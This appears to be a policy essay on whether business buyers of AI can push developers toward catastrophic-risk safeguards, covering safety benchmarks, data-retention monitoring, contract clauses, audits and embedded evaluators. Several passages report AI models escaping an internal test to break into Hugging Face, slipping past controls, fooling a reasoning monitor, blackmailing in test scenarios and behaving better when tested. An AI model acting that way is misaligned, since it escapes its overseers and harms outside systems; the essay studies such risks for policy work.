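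A buyer can protect itself by checking what an agent did instead of trusting its account. Such checks also matter for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's investigation found that one of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's written claim that it was in a simulation.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, possibly faster than people can learn to control them. A company that buys a chatbot plays no part in this research and wouldn't see it happen. But if companies pay for coding agents that can work alone for days, AI developers can use the same agents to build their next model.

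### Which safety scores rise with capability?

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper that found many safety scores rising with capability, put numbers on the difference between improving a model and making it safer. *Safetywashing* began with 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It rescaled each test so that the average score was 0 and the spread was the same for all of them. Then it used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

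capability of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled score on one test, and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for a large Mistral model.

The paper then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, scoring every test so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The paper treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

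| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising advanced models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
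| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. Many of those tests measure things that business buyers also want, such as correct and helpful answers. The paper records an argument that "alignment", the effort to make AI follow people's wishes, had in practice become "business alignment", meaning satisfying preferences about tasks like summarising and copy-editing. A developer could please its buyers with a more capable model, which would probably score higher in the top four rows and lower on biological weapons.

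The choice of formula can also decide which model scores better. A buyer may want a model whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always states 99% confidence scores about 0.05. The second model gets the better score even though it is overconfident and the first is not. *Safetywashing* found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and good Brier scores, but only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

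### Can a property rise with capability and still matter?

A property that improves as models become more capable can still matter for safety. Newer cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, and the brakes are still important. *Safetywashing* discusses a version of this argument, that even if alignment improves with capability, it could still fail in unfamiliar situations where the model's abilities continue to work. The paper responds that if scores on the usual tests keep rising while this danger remains, the tests aren't measuring such failures. It also argues that safety researchers should let others work on any problem that larger models will solve anyway.

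Both positions can be right, because a high TruthfulQA score reflects a useful quality in a model even if a rise in that score doesn't show that the developer has done any safety work. The correlations also come from 2024 models and can change. Ren and colleagues note that larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated more misconceptions, but the trend reversed with still larger models.

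Later research has concentrated on agents, and mostly finds that capability is a poor guide to their safety. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in an earlier public competition, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between scores on a science exam and resistance to hijacking, and with 13 models it could have been chance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested how far agents' results drop when something disturbs their work, and two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold on one set of tasks.

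Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). These models also seemed more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models but weakened to −0.16 across 40, so the stronger result may have depended largely on which models were included.

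They also found reasons to distrust any single safety score. In one test, models sort records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models. On another test, one of the least knowledgeable models got the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks, possibly because failed attempts count as safe.

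*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability far more than general improvements in capability would predict. So customers who ask for a safer agent could get safety improvements that they wouldn't have got by waiting for a more capable model.

### Is making AI reliable for companies safety work?

The best evidence for both sides comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took the idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers want a system to behave the same way each time, cope with disturbances, fail predictably and do limited damage when it fails. They ran 15 models, released over about two years, five times on each task. To measure consistency, they averaged this quantity over the tasks:

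(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds scores 1.

Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although the models became much more capable. Newer models broke fewer rules and judged their own chances of success better, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The small gain in reliability may partly reflect higher accuracy, because the combined score includes the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy.

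Supporters of enterprise reliability have a strong argument. *Safetywashing* advised researchers to work on problems that won't be solved just by making models more capable, and consistency seems to be one. An agent that ignores its limits in one run out of 100 is a nuisance in a shop but could cause a disaster in a power station. Companies will pay to find out why such failures happen, and their everyday use will expose far more of them than laboratory testing could. People will be able to supervise very powerful systems only if those systems behave predictably and report their uncertainty accurately.

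The case against starts from the same formula, which also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. Consistency doesn't show whether the agent is doing the right thing. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They also left deliberate attacks out of their study. Good behaviour in ordinary work doesn't show what an agent will do in an unusual situation either. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as it found in the incidents.

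Reliability also makes an agent more useful to whoever controls it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. The improvement helps a bank that wants its accounts reconciled, but it equally helps a criminal whose cyberattack takes 100 steps and a developer that wants agents to do its research without supervision.

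The objection is much weaker against permission limits and software that blocks dangerous actions, since they constrain an agent whether it is following the bank's instructions, following a hijacker's or acting on a mistake in its training. They are also the fixes that would have helped in the 2026 incidents. Raising an agent's success rate, by contrast, is safety work only for the harms that come from the agent failing at its task.

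## Have buyers changed what AI developers do?

Developers do many things that buyers like, but they might have done them even if no buyer had asked. Buyers deserve credit for a change if they asked for it first, the developer had wanted something else, and no law or competitor explains it equally well. The case that comes closest to meeting these conditions is a 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic could keep its business customers' data.

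### Promises about business data

Companies worry that a developer might train its next model on the data they send, and separately that it might keep a copy. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* explains that a developer that promises not to train on prompts can still store them to check for abuse.

OpenAI stopped training on its API customers' data by default in March 2023. Anthropic added audit logs, which record who did what in an account, with its Enterprise plan in September 2024. OpenAI began offering data storage in Europe in February 2025. Large companies were starting to buy these models in the same period, so customers may well have caused the changes. But privacy law also gives developers reason to make such changes, and a developer gives up less by promising not to train on business data if it can still train on consumers'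 conversations.

The dispute over data retention is better evidence because Anthropic wanted to keep data to help it detect misuse, and many of its customers did not want their data kept.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic starts keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements |
| June to August | Customers object, and Microsoft restricts its own use of the models |
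| 19 August | OpenAI promises to keep offering zero retention for its frontier models |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offers eligible customers zero retention until the system is ready |
| 23 November | Anthropic releases an early version of the system |

The policy applied on every platform that offered the models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. In a risk report quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy and that its business could suffer, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar policies.

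Competitors didn't follow, and customers were angry. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies that use AI, who described an "almost allergic reaction". He spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic, so he has little reason to exaggerate its troubles. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir also warned companies in July that AI developers could absorb their know-how, though both executives' firms sell their own AI products.

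OpenAI made its promise 13 days before Anthropic's reversal, so competition could explain the change as well as customer demand does. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that eight members of a banking security group had spent months working on the design with Anthropic. That work must have begun before OpenAI's announcement, though the announcement may still have sped it up. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a competitor's offer matters only if customers might take it.

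Many of these customers were also passing on rules that they had to follow themselves, so the pressure on developers came partly from existing law. Banks, law firms and drug companies face limits on who may see inside information, privileged documents or drug safety reports. If they had used a developer that stored such data, they would have had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts.

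### What happened to the safeguard

Anthropic kept its monitoring. Customers must still retain prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can now keep them in their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If a scan finds something suspicious, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but only the customer can read the conversations that triggered it.

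Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and spends a week using Claude to plan a break-in. The software links the requests and alerts the bank, whose security staff read the conversations and cancel the login. Here the new system could work better than the old one, because the bank is the victim and knows what its employee normally does.

The system works less well if the customer is the danger. If the head of a small laboratory were trying to make a pathogen, the detailed evidence would be in the laboratory's own storage, and Anthropic would have to decide what to do from the alert alone. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, which should reduce this risk. The system could also miss an attacker who splits the work between logins stolen from two companies. If the software scans each company's storage separately, neither half may look suspicious.

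Whether buyers weakened the safeguard depends on what the new system is compared with. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the older zero-retention safeguards checked each request separately. The new system improves on those, but gives Anthropic less to investigate than its June policy did. Customers who took up the temporary zero-retention offer, which Anthropic restricted to their internal business applications, presumably went back to the older checks.

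Customers did influence a safeguard against catastrophic risk here, since the monitoring looks for attempts to develop biological and offensive cyber capabilities. But Anthropic introduced the monitoring against its customers' wishes, and the customers then made it more private. They were willing to accept it once it became compatible with their own rules. It also cost them little, because Anthropic doesn't charge for the system and expects the storage fees to be trivial.

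Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security notes that these customers were large and self-selected. A small city asking a reseller for the same thing would probably not have got it.

Buyers also need to read the terms carefully, because the name of a promise can overstate the protection it gives. Anthropic describes the new system as giving the same privacy as zero retention, although the data stays in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI states in a footnote to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it will keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. In its guide for developers, OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

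### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that companies want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, buyers may be funding work on catastrophic risk without knowing it.

Anthropic's growth among businesses seems to support him. The payments company Ramp tracks what more than 50,000 American companies spend through its platform. The share paying for Anthropic's products rose from 9% in May 2025 to 34.4% by April 2026, putting Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, at 32.3%, for the first time. Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) cautions that Ramp's customers are unusually likely to be technology start-ups.

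Anthropic's share almost quadrupled in the year after May 2025. Its coding tool, Claude Code, explains that growth better than its reputation for safety, which can't be the whole explanation because Anthropic had it long before then. By February 2026 the tool was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. At Uber, the share of engineers using it rose from 32% to 84% between December and March, and the company spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Uber's engineers presumably used it that much because it was good at writing code.

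Anthropic gives a similar account in its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which people who like Claude become "advocates within their organizations", and adoption spreads from them to whole teams. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's early focus on business customers. Neither explanation requires a buyer to have compared safety policies.

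Few surveys have asked companies why they chose a model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz polled 100 technology executives at large companies, who attributed adoption to rapid improvements in capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, so it has little reason to overstate Anthropic's technical lead.

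The same survey provides some support for Amodei. Trust in the leading developers had grown over two years, and 65% of the companies preferred established vendors, partly out of trust. But "trust" could mean many things, including confidence that a vendor will protect data or still be in business in five years.

Anthropic grew even though Claude was expensive and new contracts charged for all usage on top of a monthly fee, so price doesn't explain its rise. Price does help explain why OpenAI later caught up. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts, which gave OpenAI an opening. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* adds that companies moved some work to cheap Chinese models, and that some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Fable 5.

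Those complaints suggest that safety doesn't always sell. Companies may well pay for an agent that follows instructions and stays within its limits, because they benefit from it. But guardrails against cyberattacks can get in the way of legitimate work, and Anthropic predicted that its retention policy would lose it business.

It is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost over data retention. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls that a slowdown and lists possible causes, including data retention, users' dislike of some recent Claude models, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. At 45% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so a company whose product was in demand could clearly survive having a strict safeguard.

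### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In earlier versions of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the rewritten version, in force from 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The share of Ramp's companies paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points in April alone, after Anthropic dropped that pledge. It might have risen faster if Anthropic had kept the pledge, but there is no obvious sign that buyers cared strongly enough to buy less.

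This is a poor experiment, though. In the same week, Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demands, which may have improved its reputation for keeping commitments just as the rewrite damaged it. Business contracts often run for a year, so unhappy customers may not have been able to leave by April. Many buyers may not have known about the change either. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has no question about when a developer would stop, so a city that relied on it would have had no reason to notice.

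Competition for customers may even have made the pledge harder to keep. As thezvi reads the S-1, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI, and it is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Thezvi also thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic has an obvious reason to do that in a document written for investors. Still, a developer that expects to lose customers to a faster competitor has a reason not to pause, even if no customer has ever objected to a pause.

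### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this or knew about it for several days. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models as the attackers five days later. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also broken into outside systems.

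As far as surveys show, OpenAI kept its business customers after its own agents attacked another company. In August, a few weeks after the attack, VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to build and run AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 53 chose OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

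The August figures can't show whether OpenAI would have been further ahead without the incident. A company is also unlikely to rebuild its agents on a new platform within a month. But by October OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic, according to Mint, which is some evidence against a large loss of confidence.

Customers had reasons to stay. The incident happened in a test without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and Anthropic, where they might have moved, didn't have a clean record either. They could also react without leaving. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of companies used at least three families of models, so a worried company could send less work to one of them, and the change wouldn't appear in news reports.

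Some companies did react, though mainly out of concern for their own data. Forlini reports that the incidents increased fears that a model might collect a company's data or publish it without permission. More companies became interested in "sovereign AI", meaning control over the computers, data or models they use. Some are considering open-weight models they can run themselves.

Demand for open models could make catastrophic risk worse. A developer can't monitor a model that a customer has downloaded, and Perrigo notes that users can sometimes remove an open model's guardrails and that developers can hardly take the model back after release. A bank that downloads an open model to protect its records probably won't misuse it, but the bank's money and attention may help improve models that other people can misuse. The effect may be small, because open models take more expertise to use and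 often perform worse than the best closed ones.

Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, written by lawyers, instead advises companies to review their contracts and address testing, containment, emergency shutdown, human approval for sensitive actions and help after an incident. A containment clause would be unusual because it could apply to a developer's own tests, where this incident began. But law firms often recommend terms that their clients never get, so this advice isn't evidence that buyers demanded these terms. Consultants made similar points in ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change*. OpenAI said in the same article that it would publish a technical report "for everyone", so customers could get some evidence without negotiating for it.

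OpenAI changed its behaviour. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused more training after another agent got past its controls. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions affected catastrophic risk more directly than anything buyers had asked for, but they are poor evidence of buyers' influence. The reported reasons were safety and control, and shelving the model meant giving up sales. Fear of lawsuits, new laws or losing customers could have played a part, but the incident alone is enough to explain the decisions.

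### What developers publish without being asked

If buyers wanted evidence of safety badly enough, developers would probably publish it as routinely as they publish coding scores. Stanford HAI's 2026 report lists which results the developers of seven well-known models had reported on nine tests of capability and nine tests of safety or responsible behaviour. They had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results and five of the 63 possible results on safety or responsible behaviour. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 was the only model with a score on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

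Stanford HAI points out that developers who report few results still run their own evaluations, but seldom use tests that let outsiders compare models. Some properties are also hard to score in general, because a fair hiring tool and a fair medical tool may need different measures. This is a weaker excuse for not reporting jailbreak results, since jailbreaks are a similar problem in most products. The models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so reporting may be better for newer releases.

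A buyer comparing models can therefore find many scores for mathematics and coding but very few for safety. Public comparison sites have the same bias. Developers publish the scores that help them sell their models, and there is little sign in these results that safety scores help them do so.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose, including how they build their models, what the models can do and what happens after release. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored some companies for the first time. Developers still disclosed little about training data, which the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet asks about and which many vendors couldn't describe. Buyers' questions about training data don't seem to have had much effect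 on developers.

The index may also show cosmetic influence. The five companies it scored that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. A company with that attitude would disclose enough to satisfy customers who check whether a document exists, but would stop before the information became expensive or awkward to share. The ranks alone can't prove this motive, because a company that sincerely wanted to be open but had trade secrets to protect could easily rank in the middle too.

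## What could buyers ask for that would reach catastrophic risk?

To address catastrophic risk, buyers would have to ask for evidence a careless developer couldn't easily supply. They could count independent test results when scoring bids, write the developer's safety policy into the contract, insist on outside evaluators, or buy together. Governments could also refuse to buy from developers that lack certain safeguards.

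Each of these ideas could build on something that already exists, though only the three state laws are binding:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UK assurance roadmap | Published September 2025; a consortium is working on it | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | A state agency; no developer has to hire an auditor |
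| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration starts by 1 January 2029 | People who sell audits of compliance with state law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; yearly audits start in 2028 | Large developers of the most powerful models |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; outside auditors due by 31 December | Nobody; six companies promised to follow it |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026; first teams named | Nobody, apart from any contracts with the evaluators |

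Illinois has gone furthest. California and New York already had safety duties for large developers, but Illinois added a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

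From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and gets the same fee whatever it finds. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions. But the developer writes the framework and chooses its own danger thresholds, so it could pass the audit with a weak framework, much as a company can with ISO/IEC 42001. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

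### Points for tests instead of statements

Suppose a city scores bids with 40 points for price, 50 for quality and 10 for evidence of safety. A general statement about safety gets 0 of the 10, the vendor's own test results get 2, and a good result in an independent test, with the method attached, gets all 10. One vendor has only its own results and bids $100,000, which earns the full 40 points for price. A rival with equal quality and a good independent result could bid almost $125,000 and still win, because it would get just over 32 points for price. The city would then pay for the testing through the higher price.

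A losing bidder could object that a test about pathogens has nothing to do with a parking helpline. In Britain the objection might be valid, because buyers there can score questions about AI only if they relate to the contract. Bidders that use the same developer's model could also submit the same report and get the same points.

The city can avoid both problems by scoring tests of the finished product, such as whether strangers can jailbreak it or whether an agent stays within its limits. These tests relate to the contract, and their results differ between bidders. Fixing the faults they find is also more likely to reduce larger risks. But they won't measure the underlying model's knowledge of pathogens.

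The city also has to judge whether the tester was any good. The UK government's roadmap could help eventually. According to PwC's *Video transcript*, the roadmap's next steps include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI, and a study of what information these people need.

California is further along. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, which gives developers some reason to pay for one. AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law and lets people report misconduct (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

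The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber called a register "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. SB 813 partly answers this objection, since its criteria are due a year before registration becomes compulsory. But a firm could still sell a poor jailbreak test without registering, as long as it didn't present the test as an audit of legal compliance.

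### A clause that holds the developer to its own policy

A frontier safety framework is mostly a promise to the public, which can't enforce it. A contract could make it a promise to the buyer. The US Energy Department's clause already requires advance notice of some changes to a developer's safety policies. A broader clause might read:

1. The Developer will keep to its frontier safety framework as published on the date of this contract. It may strengthen the framework at any time, but must give the Buyer 60 days' notice before weakening it.
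2. The Developer will tell the Buyer about any serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it, even if the incident happened in a test or didn't affect the Buyer. An incident is serious if a model enters a computer system without permission, someone steals a model's weights, or the Developer has used a model without a safeguard that the framework requires.
3. Each year, the Developer will give the Buyer an independent auditor's report on whether it kept to paragraphs 1 and 2.
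4. If the auditor finds a breach, the Developer will credit the Buyer with 10% of its fees until it corrects the breach. The Buyer may leave without penalty, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the breach lasts 90 days or the Developer weakens the framework.

A buyer that goes through a vendor would need the vendor to get these promises from the developer in writing.

The buyer could easily detect a breach if the developer weakened its framework, because developers publish these documents. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped its pledge to pause, would have given the buyer the right to leave.

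Incidents are harder to cover in a contract. Nobody at OpenAI knew for several days that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the 72-hour deadline for telling buyers would have started late. Buyers would still learn through the clause about incidents that never reach the news. Illinois also requires developers to report within 72 hours, but to the state, and it exempts those reports from freedom of information requests. It also defines incidents more narrowly. A break-in that injures nobody would normally count only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

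A buyer would find it almost impossible to detect skipped testing on its own. If the vendor promised a month of pathogen testing in its framework and its staff did only a week, only an auditor or a whistleblower would be likely to reveal it.

The buyer probably wouldn't switch developers. Suppose switching would cost $200,000 for the bank that pays $60,000 a year for its AI. A buyer's share of the expected loss from a catastrophe, $1,000 in the earlier example, wouldn't justify that cost. OpenAI's customers mostly seem to have stayed after the Hugging Face attack.

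That is why the draft includes an automatic credit. The bank would get only $1,500 for a breach that lasted three months, too little to justify paying a lawyer to prove it. But if 10,000 similar customers had the clause, the developer would lose $15 million, 15 times the maximum fine in Illinois for a first violation. The draft gives no credit for an incident that the developer reports on time, because punishing developers for reporting would encourage them to hide incidents.

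The developer would pay for the audit and probably raise its prices to cover the cost. Illinois will require a similar audit of the largest developers from 2028 anyway.

The best objection is that developers would respond by promising less. A lawyer who knows that every sentence in the framework could cost $15 million will replace "we will test" with "we may test". Illinois limits this somewhat by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover and requiring developers to publish their reasons for material changes. But it doesn't set the level of danger at which a developer has to act. The clause would therefore do more to stop developers from quietly abandoning their promises than to strengthen weak ones.

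### Evaluators inside the developer

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo does external evaluations, so it benefits if developers accept the argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since the models escaped during an internal test.

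In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't give them the access Altman promised.

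Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots that non-profits would fund themselves, and has given METR employee-level access.

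The White House accord is less demanding. Its signatories agreed to have an outsider assess whether their controls "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could answer yes even if the controls were too weak. The accord also sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January.

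Buyers could make the evaluators more independent by helping to pay for them. A 0.5% levy on the same 10,000 customers would raise $3 million a year, enough for six evaluators at $500,000 each, including computing costs. Sending the money through a central fund that chose the evaluators would copy part of what made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment.

METR has a six-person team at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

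Krell is right if the team has to vouch for the whole company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower job, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove particular safety claims and publish what they find. Six people could plausibly check a claim that the developer monitors every agent it uses internally. A buyer should then ask which claims the team checked, what it wasn't allowed to see and what the developer removed from the report.

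Evaluators also depend on staff who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, a contract that gives evaluators access to documents should also protect the employees who explain those documents.

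### Buying together

Sandy Springs, which pays $24,000 a year for its chatbot, can't afford to hire someone who understands a pathogen test. But if each of the GovAI Coalition's roughly 850 agencies paid $2,000 a year, the price of one month of Sandy Springs's chatbot, they could spend $1.7 million a year on a shared team to read developers' reports, test products and negotiate terms.

Shared expertise doesn't guarantee leverage, though. If all 850 agencies spent as much as Sandy Springs, they would spend $20 million a year in total, about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. A large developer could ignore them. The coalition might have more influence by telling small vendors which developers' models it will accept, because those vendors couldn't ignore the agencies and can choose which model to build on.

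Cities have less bargaining power than the banks that helped redesign Anthropic's data safeguards, so they would do better to agree on one or two conditions, such as the incident reports in the draft clause, than to send a longer questionnaire.

A shared team could also lead every member city to use the same model, and one fault would then affect them all. The team should approve several products and let each city choose.

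### No safeguards, no government contract

A national government has more leverage because it can set one condition for all its agencies. The White House budget office already requires vendors of language models to supply four items. It could also require an outside evaluator's findings on dangerous capabilities, and bar agencies from buying if the developer lacked adequate safeguards. The condition would have to cover the model the developer sells to everyone, because a terrorist could use the commercial version even if the government's version were safe. Agencies would pay higher prices, at taxpayers' expense, or have fewer models to choose from.

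The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The rules were still private in August, and smaller developers were unhappy about it (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. A purchasing condition based on secret rules would be hard for new developers to meet and impossible for outsiders to check.

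The strongest objection, illustrated by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is that a government can also demand that vendors remove safeguards. A new administration could reverse the condition by memorandum. Congress could make the condition more durable by writing it into law, with a procedure for agencies that need a model with fewer refusals, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The military would probably still get an exemption, so the condition would work best for civilian agencies.

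### Should buyers leave this to regulators?

Some people would reject all five proposals because they think catastrophic risk is a job for regulators. Regulators can demand documents from a developer and impose penalties, and they exist to protect the third parties who would suffer most of the harm. One regulator could also study a developer's reports once and share what it learned with every agency. If 850 agencies each spent 40 hours studying the same reports, they would use 34,000 hours, or a year's work for about 19 full-time staff.

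Extra safety review also delays a tool's benefits. If the tool would save a city 500 staff hours a month, a two-month delay would waste 1,000 hours. Judging by the FactSheets, many buyers would get only more vague paperwork in return. In Illinois, the Senate's text reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Choosing a supplier isn't normally regulation, but a vendor that disliked a city's terms could try to argue that it was.

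These are good reasons not to make a small city assess pathogen tests. They apply less to a large buyer or a coalition, especially before 2028, when the Illinois audits start. California won't require an audit even then, and nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House accord. Illinois leaves enforcement to its attorney general, so a customer whose developer breaks its own framework has no remedy unless the contract provides one.

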